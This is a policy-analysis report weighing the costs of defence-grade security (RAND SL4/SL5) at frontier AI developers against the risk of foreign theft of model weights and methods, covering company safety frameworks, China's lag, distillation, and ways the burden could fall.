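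Even a small loss of customers would be expensive, though. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter equals about $67 billion a year, so 1 per cent of its annual sales is worth about $670 million. At a hypothetical profit margin of 50 per cent, losing that 1 per cent would cost about $335 million a year, nearly as much as the $385 million given earlier for the building premium and security staff combined. Developers have not published how many sales they lose when they are two months behind.

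### What developers' policies allow

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

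Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind considers its security adequate if it reaches the recommended level or matches the security that others apply to similar models. The company may also lower a recommended level when publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security. For a model that can fully automate Google's AI research teams, it recommends SL4 but insists that the whole field must adopt it. In an older version, quoted by AI Lab Watch, the company warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The overview of version 3.1 omits that warning, but the matching rule can have much the same effect, because if every developer stopped at SL3, each could call SL3 adequate.

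Anthropic changed its approach most. Its earlier policy committed it to specific safeguards but let it lower them if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite in February that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest found, took effect in July and lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" among the industry recommendations for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

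Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. It can also pause in other cases, as it did in November. It activated part of the policy that month too, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report.

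Anthropic says it made the change in response to a "collective action problem", in which the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason: the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

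These clauses show that the companies take the handicap seriously, or at least want room to act on it. They don't show how large the handicap is, and a company that wanted to spend less on security would also have reason to write them.

### Why rivals cannot check each other

AI Lab Watch points out that a company cannot simply demonstrate its security level. Publishing the details of its defences would help attackers. A failed test attack shows only that one team did not get in, and much of security depends on how staff behave every day. Rivals will therefore reasonably suspect each other of cutting corners.

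A lack of information about rivals' security affects the three policies differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it may loosen its safeguards, so without that information the safeguards should stay in place. Anthropic needs strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are careful before its promise to match them takes effect, so without that evidence it is free to continue. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. Google DeepMind has to judge whether its security matches that of similar models, and its framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

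Secrecy also weakens the threat of retaliation that could otherwise sustain an agreement to harden. Suppose the points in the first table are yearly, and two firms expect to compete for three years. A firm that keeps its promise to harden earns 12 points in total. A firm that secretly breaks it earns 6 a year until its rival finds out and stops hardening too, and nothing after that. Cheating therefore earns more if it stays hidden for more than two years, which is plausible when even a firm's own staff may not know how secure it is.

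Some outside checks exist. OpenAI announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to attack its defences. OpenAI chose the firm, and the exercise is meant to find and fix weaknesses rather than give competitors a rating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a channel through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), by the forum's director, asks for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Knowing about a common attacker is useful, but a company cannot infer from it whether a rival has built a weight enclave.

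AI Lab Watch suggests a less demanding form of openness, in which each company would publish the security measures it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and disclose when it fell short of them. Rivals could still lie about their actual controls, but legislators would at least learn what the companies think the risk requires.

### What a hardened firm might gain

AI Lab Watch mentions one possible exception to the handicap: a hardened company might become the US government's preferred partner. IFP cites a rise of almost 1,200 per cent in the value of federal AI contracts in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. That figure covers all suppliers, is three years old, and does not show that agencies paid more for better-protected weights. If a developer won a tenth of that amount in a year, at a 50 per cent margin, it would earn $230 million, which is less than the $385 million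 for the building premium and staff, though a much larger contract could change the result.

Customers are less likely to reward protection against states. A bank that buys an AI service cares about its own data, and the controls that protect that data only partly overlap with those that protect the model's weights. The bank would probably suffer no direct harm if a foreign agency copied the model. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter, after the reported Mythos breach in April and the July disclosures about its models. Revenue might have grown faster without these incidents, but they did not drive most customers away.

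A firm that leaks less to competitors also keeps its advantages for longer. Suppose rivals normally learn a company's new methods after six months, and stricter security extends this to eight. For any lead based on those methods, the extra two months would offset the 1.8 months lost to a 10 per cent slowdown. This is the most promising commercial argument for hardening, but there is little evidence for either number. Aschenbrenner reports an indictment that accused a Google employee of copying AI source code into a notes app, exporting it as PDFs and uploading it to a personal account. The ordinary monitoring expected at SL3 might have caught that, so the case supports cheaper controls better than SL5.

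Even at SL5, competitors could still hire away staff who remember the methods, and could train their own models on the answers of any model the company sells. Meserole calls such training adversarial distillation when it happens at industrial scale and against the provider's terms.

Early hardening could also save money if governments later make it compulsory. OpenAI already aligns its practices with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, but neither requires SL5. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that governments require SL5 within three years, and that an unprepared company would then have to stop work for a year. That company's expected loss is 1.2 months of progress. A company that operated at SL5 throughout, 10 per cent more slowly, would lose 3.6 months. On these assumptions, operating under the controls early would not be worthwhile, but preparing for them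 could be, because preparation causes little of the slowdown.

### Ways to reduce the handicap

Remedies differ in whether they reduce a firm's direct costs or stop it from losing its position.

| Remedy | Direct cost | Lost position | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Remains | Mostly disappears if every rival complies | Someone has to check compliance |
| Subsidy | Falls | Remains | Does not buy back lost time |
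| Shared facilities | Falls for firms that need little protected space | Falls only for work done there | Rivals' secrets sit in one place |
| Readiness without activation | Partly remains | Close to zero | No full protection until activation |

A common standard deals with the larger part of the problem. Firms could agree on one voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum already works on shared practices, but a developer outside the agreement could overtake those inside it. An agreement among competitors to work more slowly might also raise harder antitrust questions than sharing information about hackers does. A law avoids both difficulties within one country, and Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in November, but inspectors would still have to enforce it. In the first game, a firm gains 2 points by breaking the rule, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the penalty has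 to exceed 8 points.

A standard could also make security cheaper. Anthropic notes that companies bound by a credible common regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, so they might need less protection. The regime would do little to reduce the protection they need against foreign intelligence services outside it.

A subsidy that covered the 2 points of direct cost would only make the firm indifferent between hardening and not hardening, because the 3-point benefit would equal the 3 points it loses to its rival. To make hardening worthwhile, the government would also have to compensate the firm for lost research time, and the two sides would struggle to agree on what the lost months were worth. Tax relief for walls and guards would be simpler to administer, but it would leave most of the handicap in place if slower research is the main burden.

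Government-owned data centres like those IFP proposes would spread construction costs, and the government could verify their security because it would control the sites. The proposed pilots would run finished models, so they would do little for researchers whose experiments slow down elsewhere. Companies would also have to trust the operator to keep each company's staff and secrets separate.

Readiness is the easiest remedy for a firm to adopt alone. IFP argues that it does not in itself slow AI progress, although it takes engineers away from other work. AI Lab Watch thinks that preparing in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, and suggests starting with the work that AI tools are unlikely to speed up. The dilemma returns when the controls have to be switched on, because each prepared firm would prefer its rivals to go first. An agreed trigger that applied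 to every developer, such as a government order or a capability test, would solve this if all of them were ready. Even a firm that activated SL5 six months before its rivals, at a 10 per cent slowdown, would fall only about 18 days behind. If its rivals had prepared nothing, it could be working alone under the controls for years.

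## Slower research weighed against theft by foreign rivals

If all American developers adopted defence-grade security at once, none would fall behind the others. Chinese developers, who are already close behind, would not have to slow down with them, so the American lead could shrink. Without that security, however, theft by spies might eliminate the lead entirely.

### Speed or secrecy

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces research and podcasts on global problems. In late June, after the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model, he added that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Sacks was speaking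 during a dispute over government limits on American models, not about security, but his argument also applies to security measures, such as approval queues, that delay American companies and not their rivals. 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about losing even a month.

In his commons argument for secrecy, Aschenbrenner reasons that keeping a lead while researching at 90 per cent of full speed is better than losing it to spies. In Situational Awareness, he also disputes the claim that the US would stay ahead after a theft because it moves faster. He argues that China may be able to build data centres faster and may take fewer precautions, so a theft that only drew the two countries level could decide the race. He adds that even a US lead of one or two months would leave no time to make very powerful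 systems safe, while one or two years would leave a reasonable margin.

Both arguments value the lead in months, so a calculation can compare them. It needs an estimate of how long the lead is.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

China's lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a paid service, while most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Many estimates of the lag therefore compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones.

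The estimates also use different tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla fitted curves to the length of the tasks that models can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

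| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months |
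| Barry | Autumn 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Chinese and US models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

Companies release models at intervals, so the measured lag depends on how the analyst fills the gaps between releases. Suppose closed models scored 48 in January and 53 in April, and a Chinese model scores 50 in July. The lag is six months measured from the January model, three months from the April model, and just under five months from a straight line between them. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes all three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers a fitted line.

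The choice of test can make a larger difference. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret. He suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the public tests, perhaps unwittingly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks to track the gap over several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era.

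Differences in benchmark scores are hard to convert into a lead in months. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put DeepSeek's best model 3 per cent behind its American rivals on one benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on another index of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28 per cent.

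The same article forecast that the lag could grow to nine months, because the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips and American developers have made their models harder to copy. It supports the forecast partly with Barry's hacking figure, which it treats as a measure of general ability. None of these estimates includes models that companies keep for internal use, so the actual American lead may be longer. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate of the lag, with three and nine as plausible extremes.

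### A break-even for hardening

Suppose the leading developers are six months ahead and look 24 months into the future. A 10 per cent slowdown costs them 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, hardening pays when

cut in the chance of theft > slowdown × horizon ÷ lead

In this example, a 10 per cent slowdown over 24 months loses 2.4 months, or 40 per cent of the six-month lead. To be worthwhile, hardening therefore has to lower the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points, for instance from 70 per cent to below 30. A 30 per cent slowdown loses 7.2 months, which is more than the lead itself, so on this measure even perfect protection could not make up for the delay.

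The table shows the required cut for other leads and slowdowns, always over 24 months. The 17 per cent column uses the earlier example that combined slower staff with lost chips. All the figures are illustrative.

| Lead | 5% slowdown | 10% slowdown | 17% slowdown | 30% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 points | 80 points | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |
| 6 months | 20 points | 40 points | 68 points | Cannot pay |
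| 9 months | 13 points | 27 points | 45 points | 80 points |

A shorter lead weakens the case for hardening, because a thief has less to take while research slows by just as much. If Raschka's 93-day figure for the lead is right, a 10 per cent slowdown would be justified only by preventing a theft that was otherwise very likely.

The formula also applies to individual controls. With a six-month lead, a control that slows research by 1 per cent has to cut the risk of theft by only 4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Developers should therefore start with the controls that slow research least, and assess how much each further control would reduce the risk.

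### What changes the result

The calculation assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's, and that all the leading American developers slow down equally, since otherwise an unhardened one would take the national lead. It also assumes that at most one theft occurs, at the start of the period, and that the thief can use the stolen material immediately.

The timing of the theft has a large effect. If it comes at the end of the 24 months, a developer slowed by hardening has only 3.6 months of its lead left to lose. An unhardened developer with an 80 per cent risk of theft can expect to keep 1.2 months of its six-month lead. A hardened developer does equally well if its risk is 67 per cent, only 13 points lower. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the extreme case, in which theft is certain without hardening and any cut in the risk helps. Late theft of weights is plausible because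 the models most worth stealing do not exist yet.

A rival may also steal more than once. If the leader rebuilds its six-month lead between thefts, a 10 per cent slowdown is worthwhile when hardening prevents more than 0.4 thefts on average, and a 30 per cent slowdown when it prevents more than 1.2. Hardening that slows research a lot could therefore be worthwhile against a state that would otherwise steal two or three models. The leader's larger supply of chips would help it rebuild its lead. According to 80,000 Hours, the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and researchers estimate that on computing power alone China should be about 13 months behind.

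Some developers would recover quickly from the theft of their weights, because they would still have their staff, chips and unfinished research. If a developer soon regains half of its lost lead, the theft sets it back three months, and a 10 per cent slowdown is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of theft by at least 80 percentage points. If it regains two-thirds, the slowdown is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely.

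Theft could do harm beyond the loss of a lead, which strengthens the case for hardening. Aschenbrenner points out that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal a model too, and that terrorists could use it without its safety training. If someone considers these harms as bad as losing another six months of lead, the cut in theft risk needed to justify a 10 per cent slowdown falls to 20 percentage points, and the cut needed to justify a 30 per cent slowdown is 60 points. Converting such harms into months is a value judgement. People who want AI development to slow down anyway might also regard part of the delay as a benefit.

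Developers could reduce the delay by preparing early and running the strictest controls only for the last six months. A 10 per cent slowdown would then delay research by 0.6 months, which would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of theft by 10 points. This approach suits model weights better than algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner argues that secrets need the strongest protection years earlier, because researchers are already working out the methods behind future models.

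Nobody has published a measurement of how much hardening lowers the risk. Aschenbrenner reports one security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance down to single digits. If a private programme cut the risk from 95 to 60 per cent, the 35-point reduction would be slightly less than the 40 points in the basic case.

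### What stolen methods are worth

Stealing algorithmic secrets would probably not erase a developer's whole lead at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. They do not estimate how much any particular theft would harm its victim, but at that rate, a thief who took six months of new methods could train as if it had 1.7 times as many chips, and one who took two years of methods could train as if it had eight times as many.

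They also report that developers increase the computing power used for training about fivefold a year. Together, the two trends multiply effective computing power by about 15 a year, and better methods account for about 40 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Stealing six months' worth of methods would therefore advance the thief by about 2.4 months. A 10 per cent slowdown would set the developer back by the same amount, so hardening would break even only if theft were otherwise certain and hardening made it impossible.

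If Greenblatt is right that better methods account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress, the same theft is worth 3.6 to 4.8 months, and hardening has to cut the risk by 50 to 67 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, and the efficiency trend ends in 2023. They also leave out the value of an idea that a rival would not have found alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who stole that method before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but could have made every later model much more useful.

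A secret's value also depends on how soon others discover it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. A thief with few chips gains less from a stolen method, though it could sell the method to someone with more. Limits on China's access to chips therefore reduce what stolen methods are worth to it.

Better training methods can still make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, though they were trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run, a figure that excludes earlier research, and analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware.

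Aschenbrenner estimates that well-kept secrets are worth as much as having 10 to 100 times a rival's computing power. If better methods bring a threefold gain each year, an advantage that large would require a lead of about two to four years in methods. He wrote in 2024 that American developers would be years ahead if they could defend their secrets. Their lead is now a matter of months, and public evidence does not settle whether this is because Chinese developers already have many of the secrets or because the secrets were never worth so much.

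### What rivals learn without stealing files

Rivals can learn from a model on sale without breaking in, by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had been doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk.

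The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). A White House memo had already accused mostly China-based actors of hiding behind proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called that accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The agencies are not neutral, but Anthropic gives its own figure of more than 151 million exchanges between Alibaba and Claude in three months.

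IFP estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Based on computing power, Chinese models would be expected to lag by 13 months, but they actually lag by about six and a half, a difference of similar size. Skilled engineers, published research and undetected theft could also explain part of that difference.

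The measured six-month lead over Chinese developers already reflects what they learn from distillation, published papers and people they hire, and a theft could still take it. Hardening could therefore help protect that lead, although some people conclude that it is pointless because rivals learn anyway. A rival that relies on distillation also has to wait until a model goes on sale, whereas stolen weights could give it the model months earlier.

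Hardening does little to stop distillation of models on sale. According to OffSeq, the agencies recommend monitoring how customers use models, sharing information about distillation campaigns and altering the answers sent to suspicious accounts. These measures apply to the service that sells the model, so they need not slow the developer's researchers. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, published in May, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would deter Chinese companies. If the nine-month forecast is right, however, limits on distillation and chip rental could together lengthen a six-month lead by three months, which is more than a 10 per cent slowdown would take away in two years.

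SL5 has a very different effect on each way of learning from a developer.

| Channel | What the rival gains | Effect of SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | A working model | Closes the channel if the controls hold |
| Hacking code, documents and messages | Methods | Narrows it |
| Recruiting spies or overhearing staff | Methods | Narrows it, at a high cost in research speed |
| Hiring former staff | Methods and experience | Leaves it mostly open |
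| Distillation | An imitation of the model's skills | Leaves it open for any model on sale |
| Reading published papers | Methods | Leaves it open |

Hiring may become a more common way for foreign rivals to obtain secrets. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the world's leading AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number now stay there to work. The SL5 draft restricts what custodians of the weights may do after they leave, but a Chinese employer could ignore a contract that an American court would enforce. A developer can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping that model for internal use, as the draft requires, but it then gives up the sales.

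### Do less guarded rivals move faster?

Many Chinese developers would avoid much of the cost of SL5 because they publish their weights and so do not have to protect them. They still keep some things private. Mozilla counted 16 notable open-weight releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Alibaba has also not released the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model.

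The most direct evidence that openness speeds progress is Mozilla's estimate that the length of task an open-weight model can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, and if both trends continued they would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the faster progress may reflect distillation rather than openness, since followers can copy what the leader has already shown to work. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026).

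Open release could still help Chinese developers as a group. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. When the Chinese companies release their weights, each can study and build on the others' best models, which the closed American companies cannot do with one another's. But openness costs the Chinese companies revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which leaves them less to spend on chips.

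The claim that friction helps China depends on the effect of looser internal security, which none of this evidence isolates. Nobody has published a comparison of approval delays or staff controls at Chinese and American developers. Chinese companies may not stay free of such controls. In September, China's state security minister warned that AI could expose the country to cyberattacks and data leaks, and that concern could lead the government to impose secrecy rules on its own developers.

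## Whether the burden shrinks as practices mature

The break-even calculation for hardening against foreign rivals assumed that security slows research by the same percentage every year. If developers get better at working under the controls, the case for hardening improves. As an illustration, if a 10 per cent slowdown falls to 5 per cent in the second year, a developer with a six-month lead loses 1.8 months over two years instead of 2.4, and hardening has to cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points instead of 40 to break even.

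The burden could shrink in four ways. Chip makers could build protection into the hardware, developers could design secure sites from the start, companies could share standards and facilities, and AI systems could do some of the security engineering. None of these would do much to reduce the burden of controls that protect a model by being slow.

### Protection built into the chip

Encryption is the most encouraging precedent. Web servers and personal computers once encrypted data with general-purpose instructions, which took so much processor time that many sites encrypted only their login and payment pages. From about 2010, mainstream processors included special instructions for the most common cipher, and it became normal to encrypt whole websites and discs. Free certificates and pressure from browser makers also helped. In 2024, RAND listed disc encryption and encrypted network traffic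 among its measures for SL2.

Confidential computing on AI chips has begun to follow the same path. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND still called it nascent and not ready for production. By 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of about 3 per cent on well-tuned servers, largely thanks to better software.

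The chip features that are still missing will take longer because designers have to add them before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want purchase contracts to specify these features, along with a built-in key store.

Once suitable chips exist, a company would have to replace only the chips in its weight enclave. Suppose it owns 100,000 chips, keeps 30,000 of them in the enclave and replaces 25,000 a year. If every new chip went to the enclave, the company could equip all of it in a little over 14 months. Other teams would have to keep older chips for longer, which would slow their research.

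Processor flaws are a less encouraging precedent. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that became public in 2018, read secrets from the traces this guessing leaves behind. Fixes that restrict the guessing lose some of the speed it provides. Later chip designs have recovered part of that speed, but researchers have repeatedly found related flaws, including a new batch in August 2023, according to RAND.

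RAND describes a similar problem with BREACH, an attack on encrypted web pages. Websites compress pages to send them faster, and the size of a compressed page can reveal something about its contents. The fix made websites considerably less efficient, and for years many operators did not fully apply it.

These cases suggest that hardware can take over extra work, such as encryption, but cannot easily remove a leak caused by the shortcut that makes a system fast. Some SL5 controls address leaks of this kind. RAND's version includes constant inference time, which means that every answer takes equally long, so a spy learns nothing from the timing. Suppose half the answers are ready in 2 seconds and half in 10. If the system holds every answer until 10 seconds have passed, the average wait rises from 6 seconds to 10. Faster chips would shorten both waits, but the protected service would still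 take two-thirds longer.

### Designing for security from the start

Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include protection against stray signals in the original design as far as practicable, because adding it later means opening finished walls and rerouting power, cooling and cables.

In the earlier one-gigawatt example, suppose security costs $4.2 billion if it is in the original design and $14 billion if the owner has to rebuild later. Designing it in is then cheaper on average if the chance of ever needing it is above 30 per cent. If the rules might also change, and a site built today has a one-in-four chance of failing the final standard and needing a rebuild anyway, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

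The rules could well change, because several expensive details of the draft are unsettled. The draft requires the racks for protected models to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, but Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a looser specification would do. They also have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They invite evidence that might change the requirements, so a developer that tests these points now could save money later.

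Early design can also reduce how much there is to protect. Every extra program, cable and account gives an attacker another way in. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that developers can reach SL5 only by radically simplifying their systems, and listed designing much simpler training software as an open research problem. Simpler systems would cost less to secure because there would be less code to review, fewer suppliers to check and fewer updates to screen. But researchers would lose flexibility, because much of the complexity exists to let them try new things quickly.

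RAND found strong agreement that companies should start with modern, well-run basic systems, because these let security staff add later controls more effectively. This supports spending early on ordinary security, even for a company that doubts it will ever need SL5. The finding does not show that the burden of the strictest controls becomes small.

### Shared standards and shared facilities

The SL5 draft lists only its additions and changes to NIST's catalogue of security controls. A company that already follows the catalogue can easily see what is new, and its auditors know the format. If each developer wrote its own version of SL5, each would have to negotiate separately with chip makers and builders.

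RAND's SL4 requires compliance with the High standard of FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, and the full SL5 standard will build on defence rules that incorporate the same standard. One agency can reuse another's FedRAMP authorisation, so a provider does not have to repeat the whole review for each customer. The first authorisation has a reputation for being slow and expensive, and a reform that began in 2025 aims to replace much of the written evidence with automated checks. This could make the paperwork for SL5 cheaper too, but it would not reduce the cost of guards, walls or background checks.

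Recent changes to the rules for SCIFs show the same division, cutting some of the paperwork but making the rooms harder to build. Decades of experience have not made SCIFs cheaper to build, because spies now have better ways to pick up stray signals than they did when the older rules were written.

IFP proposes several ways for the government to lower costs for all developers. Agencies could fund the transfer of anti-tamper technology into ordinary chip design and set up shared testbeds where engineers attack AI hardware. IFP notes that the government has withheld some anti-tamper technology because it was sensitive. If agencies released it, chip makers would not have to reinvent it.

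Sharing works best for expenses that do not grow with the number of users. If a thorough security analysis of one AI chip cost $100 million, five developers could share one for $20 million each instead of spending $500 million on five separate analyses. But any flaw the shared analysis missed would affect all five. The SL5 draft reduces this risk for links between sites by requiring encryption devices from two suppliers, but buying two of everything would use up much of the saving.

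### AI systems as security engineers

Developers already use AI for some of their security work. Anthropic has Claude review routine code changes and write replacements for outside software, and OpenAI used teams of agents to find vulnerabilities in its own research systems. Neither company has published what the same work would have cost without AI, so any savings are unknown. IFP reports that the share of companies using AI-powered security management rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024, but this doesn't show how much they saved.

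Reviewing enclave code, the largest item in the earlier staffing example, required 119 reviewers for 200 changes a week at 20 hours per change. If AI tools cut the human work to 5 hours per change, 30 reviewers would be enough and the company would save about $36 million a year, which is small compared with the $280 million annual premium on the building.

Faster approval could be worth much more. If 30 per cent of two-day experiments need approval and the wait falls from half a day to an hour, the research slowdown falls from about 7 per cent to about 2 per cent. On a $20 billion research budget, that difference would be worth about $1 billion a year. The gain would be smaller if progress depends heavily on chips.

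The saving could also disappear if AI produces more code for people to check. If the company made 800 changes a week instead of 200, at 5 hours of review each, it would need 119 reviewers again.

Rewriting old software is a larger task. According to IFP, some leading developers have up to billions of lines of code. At the earlier assumed rate of 10,000 lines per engineer per year, replacing a billion lines would take 100,000 engineer-years and cost $40 billion. If AI made engineers ten times as productive, it would still cost $4 billion. At that higher rate, rewriting the 2 million lines in the hypothetical enclave would cost only $8 million. AI therefore makes it more practical to rewrite the small part of the code that handles the weights, but the rest still needs to be isolated.

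Somebody also has to check the rewritten code. One method is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to expand its work on such proofs and make them usable by companies without specialists, which suggests that most companies cannot easily use them now. RAND's SL5 also requires formal verification of key hardware components.

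AI could be much faster than people at writing proofs that software meets its specification. This work suits a model that the company does not fully trust, because a computer can check the proofs mechanically. But people would still have to decide whether the specification describes the protection they need, since a proof covers only what the specification mentions. For example, a program proved to return the right answer may still leak a secret through how long it takes to run.

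### Attackers have the same tools

Thiergart said in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in much of the world's computing. Companies can use such tools to fix their own software, but intelligence services can also use them to collect flaws and keep them secret.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on how fast each can act. RAND cites a 2017 study in which a typical flaw stayed secret for five years after someone who intended to exploit it found it. A state that found 10 useful flaws a year, each secret for five years, would have about 50 available at any time. If AI audits helped defenders find each flaw within a year, the stock would fall to about 10. It would return to about 50 if AI also helped the state find five times as many flaws.

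The number of flaws an attacker holds that defenders don't know about affects a developer's budget. RAND notes that defences effective against an attacker with two such flaws can fail against one with 50, which is a reason for requiring eight independent layers of protection at SL5. Cheaper audits would therefore not let a company remove layers unless they helped defenders more than attackers.

IFP expects attackers to adopt AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate before using it on critical systems. The delay could be longer on an SL5 network, where updates from outside must pass screening and enclave software also needs testing and signing. China's government has a further advantage. RAND reports that Chinese law requires people who find flaws to tell the state before they tell the product's maker, so the state could learn of flaws that Chinese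 researchers find with AI before anyone repairs them.

Defenders can read all their source code, while a state attacker may have to work from the finished program. Defenders can also remove software they do not need. These advantages are greater in a small enclave than in an ordinary office network, so AI tools may lower the cost of protecting weights more than the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets.

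### Preparing now and switching on later

Readiness would delay most of the research slowdown until SL5 becomes necessary. Its proponents have given slightly different dates over time.

| Source | Date | Aim or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's report on model weights | 2024 | Critical measures may take around five years |
| Thiergart's talk | May 2025 | Readiness within three years, ideally sooner |
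| SL5 Task Force mission statement | Undated | Activation within three to six months of a decision |
| SL5 draft standard | March 2026 | Readiness by 2028 or 2029, activation within six months |

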